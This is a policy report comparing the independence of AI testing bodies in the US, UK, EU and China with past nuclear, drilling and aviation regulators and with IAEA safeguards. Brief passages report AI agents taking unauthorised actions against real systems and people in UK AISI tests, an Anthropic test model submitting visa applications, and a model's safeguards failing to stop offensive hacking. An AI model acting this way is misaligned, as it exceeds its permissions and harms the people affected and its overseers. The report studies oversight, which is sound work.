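From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission, like METI, both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors. By the early 1970s its credibility was poor, partly because at long public hearings some of its own experts voiced doubts, which the agency had played down, about whether emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished it in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while research and promotion went to a new agency that soon became part of the Energy Department.

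Congress protected the NRC well by the standards of the time. The commission has five members who serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three of them can be from one party, and the law let a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

But the NRC inherited the old agency's people and habits. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water. Much the same sequence had begun at Davis-Besse in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed on the lesson effectively. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found signs that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. The accident changed the NRC's regulation more than four years of legal separation had. Afterwards the agency stationed inspectors at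 every plant and demanded better training and control rooms.

By the 2020s, the usual complaint from both parties was that the NRC was too slow and too expensive. In 2024 Congress told the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. There is a reasonable case for this change, since blocking safe reactors also does harm, but it gave the regulator a little of the promoter's job again.

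President Trump went much further in 2025. In February he ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their major rules to the White House for review. In May he ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation limits and cut staff, as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. In June he dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without citing any of the legal grounds for removal. Another commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned weeks later. E&E News reported that a representative of Trump's cost-cutting team had told NRC officials to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested, although the NRC has said it will make its own safety decisions.

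Trump also bypassed the NRC. Another order in May 2025 had the Energy Department authorise experimental reactors itself, with the aim of starting up at least three by 4 July 2026. In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had rewritten its internal safety rules for these reactors and shared them with the companies before the public saw them. The department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional role, so for these reactors the promoter is again the regulator, even though Congress never repealed the 1974 law that separated the two roles.

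### Breaking up the offshore drilling agency

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and policed drilling safety. The revenue was usually billions of dollars a year, among the government's largest sources of income after taxes. An inspector who shut down a well would therefore reduce the revenue his own agency collected. An AI regulator would face a similar conflict if its government owned shares in a lab.

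In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and the well leaked for 87 days. A month into the spill, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency split into three. One office then collected the money, one bureau managed the leases, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement inspected the rigs.

The safety bureau no longer answered to officials responsible for revenue, and the government issued stricter rules, including a major one on well control in 2016. But that same year the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in oversight, and that the bureau still investigated accidents under procedures from before the spill. In 2019, under Trump, the bureau loosened parts of the well control rule. The bureau was still as separate from the revenue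 office as in 2016, so the difference came from the change of president.

The split also failed to address some of the conflicts that existed before the spill. Interior's inspector general reported in 2010 that inspectors in Louisiana had accepted meals, hunting trips and tickets to sporting events from oil companies, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with it. Moving the revenue collectors to another office does not address inspectors' ties to the companies they inspect. The safety rules also continued to borrow from technical standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry. Even the 2016 rule adopted the institute's standard for blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency.

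Salazar made the split by secretarial order, and Congress did not write it into law. A later secretary could therefore merge the bureaus again without a vote in Congress, and Trump's first administration considered doing so.

### Aviation and the 737 MAX

The American aviation reform was the weakest of the four. From 1958 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, killing all 110 people on board, Congress struck the word "promoting" from the law and made safety the highest priority, but kept a duty to encourage civil aviation. Lawmakers wrote in the accompanying report that they wanted to address public perceptions of a conflict and did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions.

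The FAA had long let manufacturers' employees carry out some checks on its behalf, since it could never hire enough specialists to examine every part of an airliner, and it expanded this system in the 2000s. By the time Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, an FAA office of around 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees doing work for the agency. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

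Those employees worked for the company whose aircraft they were approving. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful and let it rely on a single sensor at a time. FAA staff who had seen the earlier version never received full information about the later one. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died.

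The FAA then estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its roughly 45-year lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in the same way, killing 157 people.

A regulator with no duty to promote an industry can still rely on the companies it oversees for nearly everything it knows. Weeks before the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, Congress passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more certification work to companies, on the argument that slow certification was hurting American manufacturers against foreign competitors.

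Of the four, the FAA came closest to reporting to other states. Aviation regulators elsewhere mostly accepted its certificate for the MAX without repeating the whole examination, just as an AI verifier might accept an authority's clean report. After the second crash, they stopped trusting the certificate. China grounded the MAX within a day and the European Union a day later, while the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. Trump announced the American grounding on 13 March, after Boeing's chief executive had called him to vouch for the MAX. Europe's regulator then did its own review and test flights before letting the aircraft return.

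In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more say over which Boeing employees act on its behalf and forbade companies to pressure them. The FAA had already taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the FAA capped Boeing's production. By autumn 2025 it had raised the cap and let Boeing issue some of the certificates again.

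### Would a separate AI authority be any better?

It is hard to say how much of the improvement in these cases came from separation. The disasters that prompted the reforms in Japan and the Gulf also brought new rules, bigger budgets and public demand for strict regulators. The NRA would probably have been tougher than NISA in 2013 even inside METI. Separation probably matters more ten years later, when the public has lost interest and a minister wants to influence the regulator privately. In 2022, Japan's energy agency had to negotiate with the NRA's staff in secret, whereas it could have approached NISA within the same ministry.

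Moving an AI authority out of a ministry that held shares in a lab would be worthwhile, because the minister could no longer promote or dismiss the authority's staff, or rewrite their reports before anyone else saw them. The offshore drilling case suggests that an act of parliament would protect this separation better than a ministerial order.

A regulator's lack of expertise would be harder to fix in AI than it was in nuclear power or aviation. Reactor designs change little over decades, which gives a regulator time to train people. Methods for training AI models can change within a year, and the people who understand them best work at the labs. An authority could borrow staff from the labs, as the NRA does from power companies, and keep them away from their employer's files. But there are so few frontier AI labs that almost every file would concern either a borrowed engineer's employer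 or its competitor. An authority that borrowed no lab staff would avoid that problem, but it might not understand the training runs it was supposed to report on.

The other difficulty is that moving the regulator to a different ministry only helps if the push to promote the industry comes from a ministry. METI wanted nuclear power more than the rest of Japan's government did, so moving the regulator to the Environment Ministry separated it from the industry's strongest supporter in government. When a government sees AI as essential to its national security, its leaders themselves want its labs to win. The pressure on the NRC in 2025 came from the president, who stood above both the NRC and the Energy Department. An AI regulator would also be under the president, whichever department it was in.

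## How independent are the AI testing bodies that exist now?

The US government's main AI testing body moved closer to the president in 2026. Three people led it between April and July, it largely stopped publishing its findings, and by November its staff had been told to report informally to the White House. Its British counterpart has more money and still publishes, although no law protects it. Regulators in the European Union and China have real power over AI companies but belong to institutions that also promote AI.

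The record of these bodies shows only how freely they can publish unfavorable findings in their own countries, but a body that can't do that is unlikely to share such findings with other countries.

### The American testing body

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. It tests models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to build biological weapons, and labs take part voluntarily. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It took its current name in autumn 2026, around the time Trump ordered the executive branch to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

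In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the US government's AI-testing unit. The White House asked him to resign four days later. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose" and that the administration had declared the company a supply-chain risk. There was a reasonable objection to Burns, since a director can hardly avoid decisions about his former employer. But if those officials were right, the White House objected to him because it disliked Anthropic, and it might have accepted someone from a lab it liked.

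His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office. In May the centre announced that it would work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. White House officials told the centre to take the announcement down. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the news site Transformer, notes that the Commerce Department did not explain why it removed the testing agreements from its website.

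On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that called for a framework under which labs could voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. The limit was reportedly 90 days in an earlier draft. The order gave much of the new work to security officials. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency were to design a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and decide which models it should cover. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

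Within about a week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The tests continued in private. Hindustan Times reports that some administration officials were upset because they thought the order had a new group do work that CAISI was already doing.

Fall left in July after three months. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the Commerce Department confirmed his departure without explaining it and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head. Press reports at the time said Fall had resigned, but a later letter from Democrats in Congress cites reports that the White House ousted him.

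Members of both parties in Congress complained. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June to ask them to let CAISSI publish its research "to the extent possible". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask what justified removing the directors, deleting the agreements and blocking reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

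Much of what Budd and Khanna wanted CAISSI to publish concerned Chinese models. Budd praised its work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, and Khanna complained that it had stopped reporting how much Chinese models repeat official propaganda. An international verifier would need to know what CAISSI finds at OpenAI or Google. It would learn little from reports on Chinese models, since the US government has no reason to hide Chinese labs' faults.

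The instruction to stop publishing seems to have had an exception of this kind. In July, CAISSI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking. There is no evidence that anyone designed the instruction to spare American labs, and CAISSI's reports on Chinese propaganda stopped too. Still, the record is much the same as it would be if the government published only its rivals' failures.

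In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Four weeks later, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the tech industry.

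An informal arrangement is harder for a verifier to assess than an official transfer. CAISI is still officially part of the Commerce Department and has as little formal independence as it had in January. Its independence in practice has changed, and outsiders know this only because two former officials talked to a reporter. The departures and the deleted web page are documented, but most of what the public knows about the motives comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have lost an internal dispute.

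### Who decided on model releases in mid-2026

In June 2026 the US government intervened in the release of new models from two American labs, and its own testers had little influence on what happened.

In the first case, Amazon took concerns about safety at Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although he does not oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Lutnick then signed a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic, and the company took its Fable and Mythos models offline. The controls effectively created a licensing regime that could later apply to other labs.

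CAISSI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it, but Transformer concludes that the results had little effect on the decision. While Fall held technical meetings with the company, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council argued for terms the industry would like better. Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, and Bessent's allies thought Cairncross was too slow.

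The administration also delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and CAISSI was again only on the edge of the decision.

There is a case for letting politicians make such decisions, since voters can hold a president responsible for a bank collapse or a lost technological lead, and no test result can settle how much risk to accept. But the government published no assessment that outsiders could compare with its decision. The export controls on Anthropic could be explained by the danger of selling Mythos or by the administration's earlier falling-out with the company.

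An international verifier would have the same trouble with an American report that Anthropic had broken an agreement. A published CAISSI assessment, written before politicians got involved, would help the verifier judge the report.

The labs have mixed interests in how they are tested. OpenAI has lobbied for CAISSI to have more money and responsibility, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, has praised the centre's testing. OpenAI may sincerely want good tests, but it may also prefer a familiar civilian body with no legal powers to a security agency that could delay a release. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI adviser, has warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, whoever does it.

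### Would being closer to the White House help?

CNA reports that a White House official gave a practical reason for moving CAISSI's leaders: coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring them closer to where AI decisions are made. Six months earlier, Lutnick had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, so the move was not simply imposed on the department.

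Some secrecy is also reasonable, because a detailed account of how well a new model breaks into computer systems would interest criminals and foreign spies. Budd, who wanted CAISSI to keep publishing, agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical. But CAISSI could still publish its conclusions while keeping its methods secret. For Kimi K3, it reported that the model's safeguards failed but did not explain how to defeat them.

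Some people hope that closeness to Trump will bring CAISSI prominence and perhaps more money, according to the Associated Press. The hope for prominence is reasonable. CAISSI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, but no one in government or at the labs is legally required to listen to them. The events of June suggest that a tester working near the president's advisers would at least be heard.

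CAISSI has less hope of getting more money, because most of it has to come from Congress. It receives $10 million a year. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings this year's total to about $15 million. In June a House committee worked on a bill to raise the yearly amount to $20 million, the most House budget rules allowed. Another draft bill would authorise $100 million, but it had little chance of passing in this Congress.

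Even if CAISI gained influence, the officials who took its findings to the president could also withhold them. Kratsios and Cairncross work for Trump, and the White House, which removed Burns, could remove his successors. Fewer people outside government would know what the centre had found, because its staff would write for a handful of advisers instead of the public.

The House bill would make CAISSI somewhat more secure by writing its current duties into law. It would also commission a study of whether to move the centre from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency within the department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department instead, because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth. But the Energy Department offers federal land for AI data centres, and the Defense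 Department buys AI models. The State Department has fewer such ties, though it would probably negotiate with the verifier and would have its own reasons for wanting a summit without controversy.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, days after AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, Defense Department technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Bessent and Vice President JD Vance also sit on it.

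The force's first task is to promote American AI, which is a sponsor's role. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* quotes Trump telling it to coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It must also protect the interests of Americans. Its leaders report directly to the president and his chief of staff, so reports of a violation at a lab would go to the office with the strongest interest in American labs winning.

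The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. The charter runs for 120 days, which takes it to 12 February 2027 unless the president extends it. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees:

- reporting and response, under Michael;
- critical infrastructure, under Kupor;
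- law enforcement and responsibility, under Ferguson.

Michael's committee matters most for an international agreement. It is to set up a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). This system could become the American side of the incident channel with China. But Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes Michael's job at the Defense Department as keeping the armed forces technologically superior, and the department is a customer of the labs. If a lab reported that someone had broken into a model the armed forces were using, the warning would go first to an official with a strong reason to keep it secret.

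Two other appointments raise questions about personal ties. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has backed OpenAI, xAI and Mistral. Sacks will lead the force's study of AI risks, which Trump's council of science and technology advisers will write. The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Sacks had warned against too much testing before he began to study the risks. That is a concern even though investors know the industry and a study by people who had never met a lab's engineers might be worse.

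The force has taken a tough line in public. Its leaders told AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. But the force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so the early warnings still depend largely on the labs' cooperation.

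Spy agencies are good at keeping a lab's secrets, but a rival state would find it hard to believe a clean report from officials whose ordinary work includes deceiving it. Clayton oversees the country's spy agencies, and the NSA, which the June order put at the centre of classified testing, intercepts other governments' communications.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

UK AISI was not established by an act of Parliament and has no power to make labs do anything. Like CAISI, it depends on labs to give it access, and it is part of a government department that wants them to invest in the UK. Even so, its results over the past year have been much better than CAISI's.

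Money is part of the reason. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISSI's, while the Associated Press puts it at eight times. Transformer counts the American loan, which brings CAISSI's funding to $15 million instead of $10 million, so both ratios suggest that UK AISI probably gets between $80 million and $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times CAISSI's staff.

OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that CAISSI found. This is good evidence that the British testers are capable and have real access. The documents are weaker evidence about CAISSI, which may have found problems that nobody published. The labs also chose what to include, so a reader cannot tell whether UK AISI found anything worse.

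UK AISI publishes under its own name too. In summer 2026 it reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. The report recorded nineteen such events across ten test runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The findings were awkward for the AI industry and for the institute itself, whose tests are supposed to stay contained.

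That makes UK AISI the more credible of the two bodies for now. Its hardest test would be a finding that could lose Britain a large data centre, or a serious violation at Google DeepMind, the frontier lab based in London, and it has not yet faced either. A joint report on Moonshot's model put little at risk for either government.

UK AISI is also close to the head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the interim director appointed in September 2025 came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. UK AISI has kept publishing despite this closeness, which is evidence for the optimists in Washington. The difference between the two countries is in how their governments have behaved. A prime minister who wanted to stop UK AISI's reports could probably do so as quickly as the White House stopped CAISI's, and the institute would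 have no legal basis for challenging the decision.

### The European AI Office

The European Union's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Belfield's proposal. A lab must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. This notice is similar to the declaration an international agreement might require, but it covers only models meant for the European market, so a lab would not have to report a model it kept for itself.

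Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a lab to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a lab up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Labs can challenge its decisions at the EU's Court of Justice, so outsiders can see some of these disputes, whereas in Washington they happen in private meetings.

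However, the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes AI. Lucilla Sioli, the office's first director, had previously run the Commission's directorate for AI and digital industry. Staff who enforce the act work in the same office as staff who encourage research and innovation. The Commission also wants to raise €20 billion for "gigafactories", huge data centres where European companies could train frontier models. If one of those companies hid a training run there, the AI Office would have to expose a failure at a site the Commission had helped create.

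This dual role is much like METI's, but the conflict is weaker. The Commission owns no shares in OpenAI, and most of the labs it supervises are American. It might be lenient towards Mistral, but Schwab and colleagues estimate that Mistral's models fall below their frontier threshold, so for now Europe has little frontier development to protect.

The Commission's dependence on the United States may be a bigger problem. In September 2025 it delayed a €2.95 billion competition fine on Google by a few days, reportedly because its trade commissioner was worried about a tariff deal with Washington. Trade officials could intervene in the AI Office's decisions in the same way, and the office would have less time to spare if a training run was under way. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

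The Google case ended in a large fine, so the pressure evidently has limits. The Commission has had its powers over AI labs for only four months, too short to judge how it will use them.

### China's oversight bodies

China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is also an office of the Communist Party's central leadership. It can't be independent of the government in the way Japan's nuclear regulator is, because the party directs both the regulator and the country's AI strategy.

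Under Chinese rules from 2023, a company that wants to offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register the service. If the company breaks the rules, the authorities can order it to suspend the service. The Cyberspace Administration issued the rules jointly with six other government bodies, including the planning commission and the industry ministry, which both promote AI. An amendment to China's cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 includes both support for AI research and stronger safety supervision in the same article.

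The assessments examine political content closely, which would be of little use to a verifier. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China. A lab could therefore do a very large training run for internal use without registering anything, and the Cyberspace Administration could still truthfully report that every registered chatbot had passed.

China's counterpart to CAISI and UK AISI in international meetings is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which universities, state institutes and research labs launched in February 2025. It is a network with no legal power over companies. Some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, build large models, so they would have a conflict of interest if the association ever judged their work.

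Foreigners know far less about how these Chinese bodies behave in practice than about CAISSI. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of registered services but not its test results. Chinese officials do not brief newspapers about their disputes, and legislators do not write open letters about a director's removal. The lack of a scandal like CAISSI's is therefore not evidence that China's regulator has faced less interference.

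### Countries without a frontier lab

Most governments outside the United States and China have no national champion in frontier AI to protect. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. They looked for provisions on assessing serious risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents, and noted where a jurisdiction had none.

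Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Four in five of the institutions had mandates that predated general-purpose AI, so they mostly supervised the banks, platforms and other businesses that use the models.

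The study is a working paper that counts written provisions without measuring how well they are enforced. A body can also have influence without legal powers, as UK AISI does. The overall finding is still discouraging for an agreement that relies on national authorities. These governments have less reason than the American or Chinese government to hide a violation, but most could not compel a lab to disclose it.

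They could matter more if frontier labs train models in their data centres. An authority there would be reporting on a foreign company, so national pride would be less of a factor. But the host government would want to keep the data centre and might have few people able to tell what was running inside it.

### How the bodies compare

| Body | Who chooses its head | Budget | What it publishes | Legal powers over labs |
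|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | The administration; acting head since July 2026 | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Very little since June 2026 | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president | No published figure | Summaries of meetings | None of its own; relies on the FTC and the Justice Department |
| UK AISI | The government, through the technology department | About $80–90 million a year | Test results, including unfavourable ones | None |
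| EU AI Office | The European Commission | Part of the Commission's budget | Guidance on the rules; it must protect trade secrets | The Commission can demand documents, test models, restrict them and impose fines |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | The Communist Party leadership | No published figure for AI | Lists of registered services, without test results | Can require registration and suspend public services |

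## How do existing inspection treaties deal with a partial national authority?

Arms-control treaties leave the national authority as it is and send international inspectors who don't have to trust it. Some safety and finance agreements instead require the authority to be independent of whoever promotes the industry. These rules have changed how governments behave mainly where a country that fails to meet them could lose flights or banking business.

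### What the IAEA measures for itself

Through nuclear safeguards, the IAEA checks that states do not divert material from civilian plants to weapons. Most of its safeguards agreements follow the template in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), which requires each state to keep accounts of its nuclear material. Under paragraph 7, the IAEA verifies those accounts partly through "independent measurements and observations", so an inspector can take a sample instead of accepting the national authority's figure.

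In 1992, the IAEA exposed North Korea's false plutonium declaration by taking its own measurements, which required access to the site but not an honest national authority. The government had declared that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990, but the IAEA's analysis of samples from the site suggested that it had done so on several occasions since 1989. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste stores, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board reported it to the UN Security Council.

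*Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, an IAEA article from the mid-1970s, explains that a national system guards against diversion of nuclear material by plant operators and other people in the country. The IAEA has to consider that the state itself might be cheating, and the article says the agency cannot transfer its responsibility for detecting diversion to anyone else.

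The IAEA assumes a small risk of cheating in every country to avoid accusing particular governments. *IAEA Safeguards: Implementation at Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (IAEA, 1985) compares this to airport security, where staff screen every bag without suspecting any particular passenger. An AI verifier could make the same assumption about every country, and a government with shares in a lab could then accept inspections without admitting that its national authority was biased.

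According to the same booklet, the IAEA believed that its statute did not let it search for secret sites, so it checked only what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission, which dealt with the inspectors, had itself run the programme for most of the 1980s.

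In 1997 the IAEA approved a voluntary Model Additional Protocol. It requires states that accept it to declare more and gives the agency more legal authority to look for undeclared activities. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that by mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 47 of them had no additional protocol.

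INFCIRC/153 also limits what a government can gain by obstructing inspectors. Under paragraph 19, the IAEA's board can go to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that no diversion took place, without having to prove that the state diverted anything. The IAEA is similarly strict with 13 states whose old agreements suspend most of its checking rights. It no longer draws any safeguards conclusion about them, even though nobody has accused them of cheating.

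### Who has to be independent of whom?

Paragraph 81 is the closest thing in INFCIRC/153 to a test of independence. It lists what the IAEA should consider when deciding how often and how thoroughly to inspect a plant. One item is how far the companies that run the plants are "functionally independent" of the national system that accounts for the material. If a plant's own employees keep the state's accounts, the accounts contain only the company's own claims, which is a reason to inspect more.

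This test separates the operator from the state, but it does not cover the relationship between the regulator and the sponsor. A US authority could pass a similar test even if the government owned half of OpenAI, as long as OpenAI's staff did not do the authority's work.

Paragraph 81 also operates only below a ceiling, which depends on the plant and its material. The IAEA can spend at most 50 person-days a year on routine inspections of a reactor. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the formula is:

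maximum person-days a year = 30 × √E

Here *E* is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". For plutonium, these are ordinary kilograms. A plant that handles 900 kilograms of plutonium a year could get up to 900 person-days of inspection (30 × √900), or three inspectors working all year. The ceiling for such a plant is never below 450 person-days. If the national authority looked unreliable, the IAEA could inspect up to the ceiling but could not raise it.

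The IAEA does not treat a government's motives as a reason to inspect more. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives an exhaustive list of six factors that can affect how the agency inspects a country, and rules out political considerations. One factor is the technical capability of the national system. The examples include whether the authority inspects plants, has its own equipment and reports data that meet international targets, but none concerns whether a ministry wants the industry to grow.

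More recently, the IAEA has tied its inspections to how quickly a state could obtain material for a weapon, a rule it can apply without judging the government's honesty. It gives more attention to routes that would take two years or less, or that involve the most sensitive material, than to slower ones.

Such caution is reasonable because states resent inspectors who treat them differently from their neighbours. A verifier that inspected American labs more often because the US government had bought shares in them would face the same complaint. Negotiators could reduce the problem by making the size of a government's stake a criterion in the agreement for how often to inspect any member's labs.

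In the United States, an agency that promotes nuclear energy has also acted as the national authority for some nuclear sites. Sanders (1981), in *Details of International Material Control and Accounting*, explained that the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, oversaw safeguards at private plants. The Energy Department had a parallel role at plants run by its own contractors. The United States also kept sites of direct national security significance off the list from which the IAEA could choose. This exclusion did little damage, because the country already had nuclear weapons and had accepted inspections mainly to encourage others. Under an AI agreement, however, other states might specifically want to check a lab's work for the armed forces.

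### Advisory missions by invitation

The IAEA examines whether a national safeguards authority is separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy, but only if the government asks it to. It does so through the advisory missions to national safeguards systems that it has offered since 2004. *IAEA Safeguards and SSAC Advisory Service Guidelines* (IAEA, 2021) states that the authority should be "separated legally and administratively" from these bodies and from those that run nuclear plants.

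A typical mission has four to seven members and lasts three to seven working days. The government and the IAEA agree on its scope and membership. The government fills in a self-assessment beforehand and selects the organisations whose representatives the team interviews. The guidelines state that the mission "is not a safeguards inspection". The report goes to the government, the people who contributed to it and relevant IAEA staff, and the government decides who else can read it. By October 2021 the IAEA had completed 24 of these missions in 23 countries.

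The missions have much the same weakness as the 2007 safety review that found NISA independent, but two of their rules are worth copying. The national authority can correct factual errors in the draft report but cannot change its recommendations. Any safeguards inspector on the team comes from a section that does not inspect the host country, so no inspector has to criticise officials they will need to keep working with.

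An IAEA advisory mission mainly helps an authority that wants to improve, because one that hides violations has little reason to invite it. APSN's *IAEA SSAC Advisory Service Missions (ISSAS)*, a page from a network of safeguards bodies in Asia and the Pacific, describes the mission's report as leverage with national decision-makers. For example, an authority without enough inspectors can show the report to the finance ministry when it asks for money to hire more.

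### Inspectors from a neighbouring country

Two regions have added another inspectorate between the national authorities and the IAEA.

European Commission inspectors check civilian nuclear material in the European Union under the 1957 Euratom treaty. They can enter plants, see records and question staff, and the Commission can punish companies directly. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel factory under outside administration for four months for breaking the rules on nuclear material. Because the inspectors work for the Commission, the French government cannot dismiss a French inspector for an awkward finding at a French plant.

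Euratom inspects nuclear facilities, but its treaty also makes it responsible for helping nuclear industries grow quickly. The IAEA has shared inspection work and equipment with Euratom since the 1970s, and more closely since 1992, while keeping the right to reach its own conclusions. A European AI inspectorate would need the same kind of check from an outside body, because the Commission also promotes AI.

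Argentina and Brazil, former nuclear rivals, created a joint agency called ABACC in 1991. Its inspectors from each country examine the other's plants, and the IAEA inspects both countries as well. Brazil's national nuclear commission long regulated the industry while controlling the state company that made nuclear fuel. Brazil did not pass a law to create a separate regulator until 2021. ABACC worked around this conflict of interest for three decades by sending Argentine inspectors, who had no stake in the Brazilian company.

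Inspectors from rival countries have a reason to be thorough, but they can also be lenient with each other. ABACC's inspectors usually work for their own countries' nuclear bodies between missions, and each side knows that the other will inspect it too. Neither Argentina nor Brazil has accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol.

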